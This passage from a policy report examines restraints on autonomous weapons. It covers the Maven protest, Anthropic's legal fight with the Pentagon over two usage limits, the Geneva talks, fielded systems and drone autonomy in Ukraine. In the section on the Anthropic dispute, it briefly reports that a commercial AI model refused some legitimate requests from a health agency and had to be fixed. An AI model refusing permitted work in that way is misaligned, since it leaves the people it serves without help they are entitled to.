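Kendall thought the restraint could lose a war. He expected enemies to decide faster because they would care less about killing civilians. He described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed by itself, then waited for a person to shoot. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said. Work shared some of this worry. Slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, quote him asking in May 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors' "Terminators" turned out to make faster decisions, "even if they're bad." Army Major John Brock made the wider case in his 2017 master's thesis, *Why The United States Must Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

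Army leaders answered Kendall the same day. Patrick Murphy, the service's second-ranking civilian and an Iraq veteran, said soldiers' duty to protect civilians was "not something we're going to compromise". A Pentagon spokesman then emailed Breaking Defense to say that Kendall had never suggested changing the policy. After seeing the department's top weapons buyer corrected for raising the question, a program manager might well have decided not to raise it.

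Kendall's argument is strongest for a tank under fire, where a second may decide who survives and the incoming shot shows where the enemy is. Speed matters much less for a munition that has an hour to search. Horowitz makes the better argument for that weapon, which is that the United States could not count on radio links in a Pacific war, so an operator might be unable to approve the attack. Fast decisions can also hurt the side that makes them, as when a Patriot system in automatic mode destroyed an American jet in 2003.

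Doctrine could restrain these weapons only while officers believed that a ban existed and did not want the weapon badly enough to check.

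## Refusal from outside: companies, campaigners and governments

Companies and campaigners can slow the development of a weapon, as officers and officials can. A company can refuse to supply part of it. Campaigners can make it embarrassing to build, and they can press governments to outlaw it.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google supplied some of the software. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and a few resigned in protest. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

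Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and American forces have since used the system in war. Google dropped its pledge about weapons in February 2025. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

The protest changed the supplier for a few years, but the project continued. The case is also only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because Maven's software marked objects for people to examine and did not fire weapons.

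### Anthropic's two restrictions

The best-known refusal since then came from the leaders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Judge Rita Lin described the company's dealings with the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which Directive 3000.09 does not define. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

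In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The word "lawful" offered little protection against autonomous weapons, because American law does not prohibit them and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive. Using Claude to choose a weapon's targets could therefore have been lawful, as long as the weapon met the ordinary laws of war.

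Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon under the directive. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Unlike the manufacturer of SWORDS, which had defended its robot to doubtful officers, Anthropic doubted its own product while the customer still wanted it. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so better test results might not have changed its mind.

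Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade defense contractors to do business with the company.

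The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon also required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic's lawyers called contradictory. The requirement suggests that the military could not replace Claude immediately but expected to do so within six months. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon had a particular autonomous weapon in mind for Claude, so the refusal cannot be said to have delayed one.

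### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran.

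Lin gave her full ruling, again for Anthropic, on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied it a fair process. The government's evidence consisted of a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect, which left officials' distrust of the company as the remaining justification.

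Lin did not believe Pentagon officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. Just afterward, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with the company and telling it "we are very close here". MeriTalk noted that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose a different AI vendor by lawful means.

The appeals court ruled the other way on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

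Supporters of the government think the company's motives don't matter. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute, the only group that filed a brief on the government's side of the appeal. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that one that has become part of military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In Thayer's view, the company's power to withhold or alter the technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, had similarly said after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

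Thayer is right that a supplier can disrupt an operation without meaning to. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. A refusal like that in the middle of a battle could be serious. But the military was using a separate version with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic could not access after delivery. The record Lin described supports a worry about models in general more than one about Anthropic. The Pentagon could also have dealt with the risk by changing suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help it do, without forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

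Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own procurements under the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

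If Anthropic wins, it can refuse without being blacklisted, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a model elsewhere.

### NSPM-11 and the timing of a refusal

While the appeal was pending, the White House issued NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum that bars companies from disabling deployed models without approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The memorandum also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

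The rule would have made little difference to Anthropic, which could not switch off the military's version of Claude. It matters more for a company that runs a model on its own servers and could cut off a customer. A commander would understandably want the rule, since nobody should lose a tool during an operation because of a dispute over contract terms.

Combined with Hegseth's clause, though, the rule means that a company has to object before it signs, when it may not know which weapons, if any, the military will connect to its model. Unlike the maker of a missile seeker, which knows what it is selling, a firm that sells a general-purpose model under a clause allowing "all lawful uses" agrees in advance to uses that nobody has thought of yet, limited only by the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

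### The campaign and the failed talks of 2021

Campaigners have been trying to change the law since 2013, when a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Most of their effort has gone into the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, but they decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

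The talks failed in December 2021. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, Fortune, 2021) reported that the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel opposed binding restrictions. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called the meeting "a car crash". The delegates agreed only to keep talking, which the American representative called "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

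Coyle and other campaigners wanted to move the issue to a forum without a consensus rule, as Canada had done for the ban on anti-personnel mines and Norway for the ban on cluster munitions. The United States joined neither treaty, but the mine ban still affected it. Many manufacturers stopped making mines, and in 2014 the American government promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. A later administration withdrew that promise in 2020. The pressure worked on a country outside the treaty only while its leaders were willing to respond to it.

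Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the 2021 talks, doubted that the method would work again. He argued that countries will not give up autonomous weapons alone if they expect an enemy to have them. He also argued that governments knew what they were surrendering when they banned mines, because armies had used mines for decades. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers weakens the second objection, since members of the same convention agreed to it before such lasers were in wide use. But the first objection still applies, because many armies now think they need autonomous drones, while few thought they needed blinding lasers.

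The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to work with the interests of the big powers by suggesting a ban only on small autonomous weapons designed to attack individual people. Terrorists could use swarms of them for assassination or mass murder, so even the United States and Russia might want them outlawed. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the campaign, called this a fringe view and said large autonomous aircraft worried campaigners just as much. Banning only the small weapons would not have affected most of the programs in this history, but the countries blocking the talks had most reason to accept this version.

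Some countries that backed a ban were careful to limit its scope. China supported a binding agreement but defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that the agreement would not have covered much of the equipment China was developing. Britain's 2017 definition was narrow enough to have the same effect.

### One word in Geneva

The convention's members met again in Geneva in November 2026, the year António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set as the deadline for a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 countries, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or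 were open to negotiating one. Either way, that is most of the convention's 128 members.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so its view of who was to blame is not neutral, but it is specific about the successive drafts. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed all the operative parts of the proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the majority offered a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand. By around two on Saturday morning, the proposal had been reduced to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced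 "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The agreement of November 21 gives a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The members put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST reports that Russia argued existing law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Both countries will have a veto over the decision.

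Participants disagreed about how much this achieved. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that the experts should work out which weapons existing law forbids and which it allows but governments can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The convention's members have never agreed on such a list, so one would be useful. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

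The outcome is slightly better for campaigners than the 2021 outcome, because the experts now have to produce a text by a deadline. It imposes no restraints before 2028. If the text becomes a binding protocol, it will apply only to countries that accept it.

### Public opinion

Campaigners can fairly say that much of the public agrees with them. In a 28-country Ipsos survey that the campaign commissioned and published in early 2021, about three in five respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war and about one in five were in favor. Ipsos had told respondents that these weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones that people control.

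The survey predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, and attitudes may have shifted since. Its wording leaves out circumstances that might change people's answers, such as an enemy who already has the weapons, or targets that are missiles rather than people. The opinions people give pollsters also do not necessarily affect how they vote. The American government opposed binding rules in the year the survey came out and again in 2026, under presidents of different parties.

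### Did outsiders end a program?

No known record shows that a military cancelled any of the twelve stalled programs because a company refused, campaigners objected or diplomats were negotiating. Six had ended before the campaign against autonomous weapons began. Officials gave other reasons for ending the later ones, such as price or a change of mission, and the evidence for those reasons is reasonably good.

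Outsiders had more influence on wording than on the programs themselves, as when the Army rewrote its advertisement for ATLAS. In Geneva, a week of debate over which verbs to use produced no new rules for armies.

Refusals also affected who does the work. Google left Maven for a time, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. Thousands of researchers have pledged not to help develop autonomous weapons, which may make it harder or more expensive to hire good engineers. Nobody has measured that effect, and counting cancelled programs would miss weapons that were never designed because the right people would not work on them.

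Employees have continued to speak out since 2018. In March 2026 a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic as individuals, not on behalf of their companies. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries also filed one. But the employees' brief can't change what their own companies sell, as Google's staff did in 2018. Hegseth's remark about other vendors explains why one company's refusal had so little effect on the military's plans. Anthropic would have had far more leverage if the other leading AI companies had insisted on the same two limits.

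Refusal from outside could hold back a weapon only if every supplier able to provide the technology refused, or if the governments that wanted the weapon accepted a binding rule against it.

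## The autonomous weapons that were fielded, and what war changed

Some weapons that choose their own targets entered service in the same decades as the programs that stalled, and faced the same kinds of officers, budget staff and critics. A restraint that applied equally to the fielded weapons cannot explain why the others stalled.

| Weapon | In service from | What it finds or selects by itself | Use | Main objection |
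|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR mine (US) | 1979 | Submarines passing nearby | Attack, from a fixed spot | Little about autonomy |
| Phalanx gun (US) | 1980 | Fast objects approaching the ship | Defense | Accidents, but no campaign to remove it |
| Aegis in automatic mode (US) | 1983 | Aircraft and missiles that fit the crew's rules | Defense | Confusing displays |
| Harpy (Israel) | About 1990 | Enemy radars | Attack | Its sale to China |
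| Sensor Fuzed Weapon (US) | 1990s | Vehicles beneath the falling bomb | Attack | Its resemblance to a cluster bomb |
| LRASM (US) | 2018 | A ship that people chose, picked out from others nearby | Attack | Whether it is really semi-autonomous |

### Phalanx and Aegis

The Phalanx has two radars. One searches for objects closing on the ship, and the other tracks both the target and the gun's own bullets so that the software can correct its aim. A missile skimming the sea at 300 meters per second crosses the last 1,500 meters, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds, which is too little time for a crew to approve each shot.

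Aegis links a warship's main radar to its long-range missiles. Its crew can write rules in advance that define a threat by its speed, height, course and lack of a friendly identification signal. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at whatever fits those rules unless someone intervenes. The important human judgment therefore comes earlier, when officers write the rules and decide whether the situation is dangerous enough to turn that setting on.

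The Phalanx stayed in service despite accidents. In the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at a cloud of decoy material that the battleship *Missouri* had released, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American jet that was towing a practice target, though both fliers survived. The SWORDS robots never shot at anyone by mistake, yet they remained behind sandbags in Iraq.

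One reason for the difference is that a ship's captain expects to be blamed for not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not set the Phalanx to fire automatically, and the Navy relieved the captain of command. Fourteen months later the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy did not punish that captain. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending toward them, and a person gave the order to fire. People used the case to argue for clearer displays, and the Navy kept building Aegis ships.

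Ship defenses also have an undisputed use, which is shooting down incoming missiles. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile from Yemen's Houthi movement that had come within about a mile of the ship. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an extra $78.5 million for ship missile defenses and close-in guns.

### Harpy, LRASM and two bombs' worth of exceptions

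A crew launches the Harpy, an Israeli drone, from a truck toward an area where they expect enemy air defenses. The drone circles for hours, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored list, and dives on a match. Israel sold it to several countries, including China in the 1990s. The sharpest objection came from Washington in 2004 and 2005, when Israel planned to service China's Harpys. American officials worried about the threat to Taiwan and to their own forces, and did not object to the drone's autonomy. Critics of autonomous weapons have instead objected that a Harpy cannot tell whether a radar stands on the roof of a hospital.

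The United States also tried to build a weapon for the same job. Its Tacit Rainbow missile was meant to loiter over enemy territory and attack radars, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 amid development trouble and shrinking budgets. The Pentagon also had less need of it, because the Cold War had just ended and American aircraft already carried fast anti-radar missiles. Israel's fielding of such a weapon therefore doesn't show that reluctance stopped the American one.

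Israel later built the Harop, a related drone with a camera that lets an operator choose the target and call off the attack. So the US Air Force, which demanded a data link on LOCAAS, was not alone in wanting one. The operator also made the weapon more useful, because a person watching through the camera can find targets that emit no signal.

LRASM, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, revived the role that the anti-ship Tomahawk once filled. People choose the target ship before launch. If the missile then loses satellite navigation and its communications link, it can still steer around threats it detects and use its sensors to tell the chosen ship from others nearby. In a 2013 test off California, a bomber launched one toward a group of three ships, and the missile hit the intended ship after contact with its operators had ended. The Air Force declared LRASM ready for early use on B-1 bombers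 in December 2018, and the Navy did the same for the Super Hornet a year later.

The Pentagon classes LRASM as semi-autonomous, so it did not need senior review. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, objected that software able to pick one ship out of several is selecting its target, whatever the label. The label is reasonable if the crew has identified a particular ship and knows roughly where it is, but less so as that information ages, because the missile has to sort through more ships to find the right one. The dispute did not delay the missile. The Senate's bill includes $1.5 billion for more LRASMs and a related land-attack missile.

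The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a bomb that releases 40 small warheads, each with a sensor that detects vehicles below it. The pilot aims at a group of vehicles, and the warheads cover an area a few hundred meters long. The Air Force first used it in combat in Iraq in 2003. The CAPTOR mine held a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed and released it when it detected the sound of a submarine.

### Testing the pattern

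A simple explanation, based on Phalanx and Aegis, is that militaries accept autonomy in weapons that are aimed at objects rather than people, defend rather than seek out targets, act when humans are too slow, and take nobody's job.

That explanation does not hold as a general rule. Of the six weapons in the table, only the two ship defenses have to react within seconds, and the other four are used to attack. All six search for objects rather than people, though submarines, warships and most military vehicles have people inside. None took over a job that a service prized. But LOCAAS also searched for objects and took nobody's job, and the Air Force let it lapse.

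The fielded weapons differ more clearly from LOCAAS in having fewer things they could mistake for a target. Few civilian objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile or give off an air-defense radar's signal, and the open sea has far less clutter than the countryside LOCAAS was meant to search. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon searches only the ground its pilot aimed at. Designers could therefore make a weapon acceptable without very intelligent software by choosing a distinctive target or a small search area.

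A low risk of mistakes did not always protect a program. The Army cancelled SADARM and BAT, which hunted armored vehicles on much the same principle as the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Six successes chosen because they are well known cannot establish a rule, but they do show that the American military never had a general objection to weapons that fire without a person's approval. Its caution was narrower, and of the six, only the Harpy, which is not American, both searches a wide area and picks the target entirely by itself.

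### Jamming and the last few hundred meters

Most of the stalled programs belonged to militaries that could afford to wait. Since 2022 Ukraine and Russia have had urgent reasons not to.

CSIS reports that by mid-2026 drones flew about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. Few of these drones choose their own targets. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, and a pilot steers a small first-person-view drone by watching its live video.

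A first-person-view drone needs a crew of three to six, including an engineer who prepares the explosive and an operator who watches for jamming, and the crew are targets too. In July 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, described a Russian unit called Rubicon whose task is to hunt drone operators. Fedorov wanted operators to fly drones from any city in the country and later to hand more of the work to software, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Keeping drone pilots alive is one reason Ukraine wants autonomy, unlike the American Air Force, which resisted drones partly to preserve its pilots' role.

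A drone's radio link is weakest as it drops toward its target, because hills and buildings block the signal and the enemy's jammers are closer. The simplest solution is for the pilot to mark a vehicle on the screen while the video still works. The software then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle after the link fails.

Even limited automation seems to make drones much more effective. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree, since the success rates imply an average of 5 to 10 drones per target before and about 1.3 after. But the drones do not strike precisely, and Ukrainian forces sometimes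 count a hit within a reasonable distance as good enough. That may be acceptable for a fuel depot, but not for a vehicle on a street with civilians nearby.

Both armies found it hard to adapt drones with machine learning to the front in 2024 and early 2025, and Russia's Lancet-3 reportedly had trouble with its automatic lock-on, according to the Institute for the Study of War. To get around jamming, both also turned to mass-producing drones that unspool a thin fiber-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal to jam, though it adds weight and can snag or break. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone pilot who had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and that he expected to see more fiber-optic drones.

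Urgent need does not always produce autonomous weapons directly. Jamming created a strong demand for drones that could finish an attack alone. When the software worked less well than hoped, the armies met part of that demand by connecting drones to their operators with a cable, which kept a person in control.

Ground robots have followed a similar course. According to CSIS, they evacuate the wounded, carry supplies, and lay and clear mines. Ukrainian units have also armed some of them. In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground robots and flying drones and no infantry. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. People steered the robots in both cases. These are the brigades' own accounts, but they describe the kind of mission that American commanders refused to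 give SWORDS, with a similar degree of human control. A robot's faults were easier to accept in Ukraine because the alternative was to send soldiers across open ground under enemy drones.

### The V2U and the test nobody has confirmed

Russia's V2U is the best-documented candidate for a fielded drone that finds its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed it at an exhibition in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the intelligence service described the drone's main feature as the ability to search for and select targets with AI. The drone runs on ordinary commercial parts, including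 a Chinese minicomputer built around an American Nvidia processor.

Russia flew few V2Us. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who posts as Serhii Flash, estimated 30 to 50 flights a day across three parts of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. That is about 900 to 1,500 a month, while Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If Russia's total was similar, V2Us made up less than 1 percent of it. The accounts also come from Ukrainians examining captured drones, which can show what the V2U was designed to do but not how often it hit a tank instead of a tractor.

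CSIS defines a fully autonomous drone as one that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, identifies the target and decides how to attack it. The V2U still falls short of that definition. Most drones do not qualify because they depend on a constant link to an operator, and CSIS dismisses many claims to the contrary as marketing. CSIS attributes Russia's lead partly to the absence of the ethical and legal limits that bind Western forces. That may be true, but both armies had trouble with lock-on software, so rules are unlikely to be the main reason.

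The CSIS standard is also much stricter than the definition in Directive 3000.09, which the Harpy met decades ago. A V2U that attacks a truck chosen by its own software would meet that definition too, even if it navigated badly.

Newer evidence also points to Ukraine. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in August that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claimed drones in a test had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The government has not confirmed this, and a developer benefits from appearing to be ahead. Officially, Ukraine does not field such weapons and prohibits the use of AI in the last stage of an interception. If that prohibition covers ground attacks, it is hard to reconcile with software that guides a drone after it loses its link to the operator. In that case, either officials define the last stage narrowly or practice at the front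 has gone beyond the policy.

A similar claim from Libya has never been settled. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters there the year before, and that the manufacturer had programmed the drones to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish whether the drones had attacked that way in Libya. Outsiders usually cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target.

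### American orders and the money behind them

After watching the war, the United States began to change how it bought drones in 2025. That July, Hegseth cancelled policies that had slowed the purchase of small drones and let colonels and Navy captains buy and test them directly. Every Army squad was to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of fiscal 2026. A $1 billion buying program, Drone Dominance, followed in December. These orders left Directive 3000.09 as it was, and most of the drones they covered would have human pilots.

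On September 30, 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department still faced severe technical and structural bottlenecks in buying and deploying affordable drones in large numbers. CSIS found that the buying programs had money and speed, but called the purchases "the easy part". The harder part is software that lets every service's drones share targets and airspace. Ukraine has a common system, Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers. The American services are each building their own, including the Navy's Project Overmatch and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. The services' separate identities, which shaped the earlier drone programs, are shaping this software too.

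Hegseth also tried to speed up the approval process. A July order put a single manager in charge of uncrewed systems for attack and defense (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A memorandum of September 28 told reviewers to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It sought shared safety data and faster permission to use radio frequencies, and it aimed to cut software approval for tested systems from months to days or weeks. The memorandum changes the incentive that kept SWORDS idle, since a reviewer who says no now has to account for the delay. It applies to defenses against drones, where the directive's exemptions already made autonomy easiest to field.

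The largest effort was the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon created in late 2025 and which absorbed Replicator. Defense One attributes Replicator's trouble partly to its lack of a permanent home and steady funding, which DAWG was meant to provide. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much and more than it requested for the whole Marine Corps, as The Cipher Brief noted.

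Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that officials had said little about its progress. So the Pentagon was asking Congress to fund a group whose results were mostly unknown to the public.

Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Hurst said this gave the department more time to spend the money and suited fast-changing technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Relying on reconciliation was risky because Congress might never pass the bill.

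Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) found that none of the spending bills in Congress included that money. The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG $1 billion. The Senate committee added $3 billion in regular funding and spread it across the services. Either sum would be a large increase over 2026, but $3 billion is less than 6 percent of the request. Sending it through the services would also work against the main purpose of a central group, which was to avoid leaving drones to organizations that prefer other equipment.

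The senators objected to one-time funding, arguing in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that drones and munitions need steady annual budgets. They noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The same dispute cost the Pentagon's industrial-base account $40.6 billion, so the cut is poor evidence that Congress distrusts autonomous weapons.

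DAWG now looks very unlikely to get the requested $54.6 billion. Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said on November 23 that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. Coons expected a total defense budget closer to $1 trillion than the $1.5 trillion the administration had requested. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on the regular spending bill either. At that point, Congress had approved $225.9 million for DAWG.

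### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's newest plan targets the services' control over what they buy and whom they promote. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, under an existing command. By September 30 this had become a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers to buy equipment and develop its people that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Armed drones have often lacked a group of officers whose promotions depend on them, and Hegseth also announced new career paths for robotics specialists that would create one.

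The similar command in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would also have a four-star commander. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would help the military "go fast" and later hand the training and equipping of drone units to the services, so it would bypass the services only temporarily. The House bill has no matching provision, according to Federal Budget IQ, so negotiators would have to decide whether to keep the command.

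Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command, so the services will still have a role in it. That may help the command find trained people quickly, but it also gives the services a way to shape the command around the aircraft, ships and vehicles they already favor.

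A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead the team. West is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which managed Replicator, and Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed uncrewed systems. Vincent reported that their November 30 memorandum set a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. They planned to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of December and to choose a commander for the president to nominate by January 7.

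The start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). By early December 2026 the command had an approved mission, a planning team and a schedule, but no commander, and Congress had passed no law to establish it. Its mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers, which leaves open whether people or software would choose their targets.

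## Would these restraints hold for more capable AI?

Current AI models recognize objects in pictures far better than the LOCAAS software did, and some can work through a long task from a general instruction. Better software directly removes restraints that came from the machine's poor performance. It has less direct effect on restraints that came from people's authority, careers or willingness to refuse, and it could make testing a bigger obstacle.

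### Commanders

Officers could keep SWORDS idle because they had the authority, expected more blame for an accident than for an unused robot, and had soldiers who could do the job. At the end of 2026 they still had that authority, but the other two conditions had weakened.

Pentagon leaders now blame people for delay. Hegseth said in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In October a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told reporters that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy", as Vincent reported. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, holds commanders personally accountable, but for censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal's summary.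 An officer whose drones killed the wrong people would still be accountable under the laws of war and ordinary discipline.

Carrying out strikes with crewed aircraft also takes increasing resources. After an American F-15E went down over Iran on April 2, 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. A commander with a drone that could make the same strike would find it hard to justify not using it.

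But more capable AI also gives commanders new reasons to doubt their weapons. An officer could learn the faults of SWORDS because the robot stayed the same. If engineers retrain a drone's software every few weeks, an update may remove one fault and add another, and the officer can't see the change by looking at the drone.

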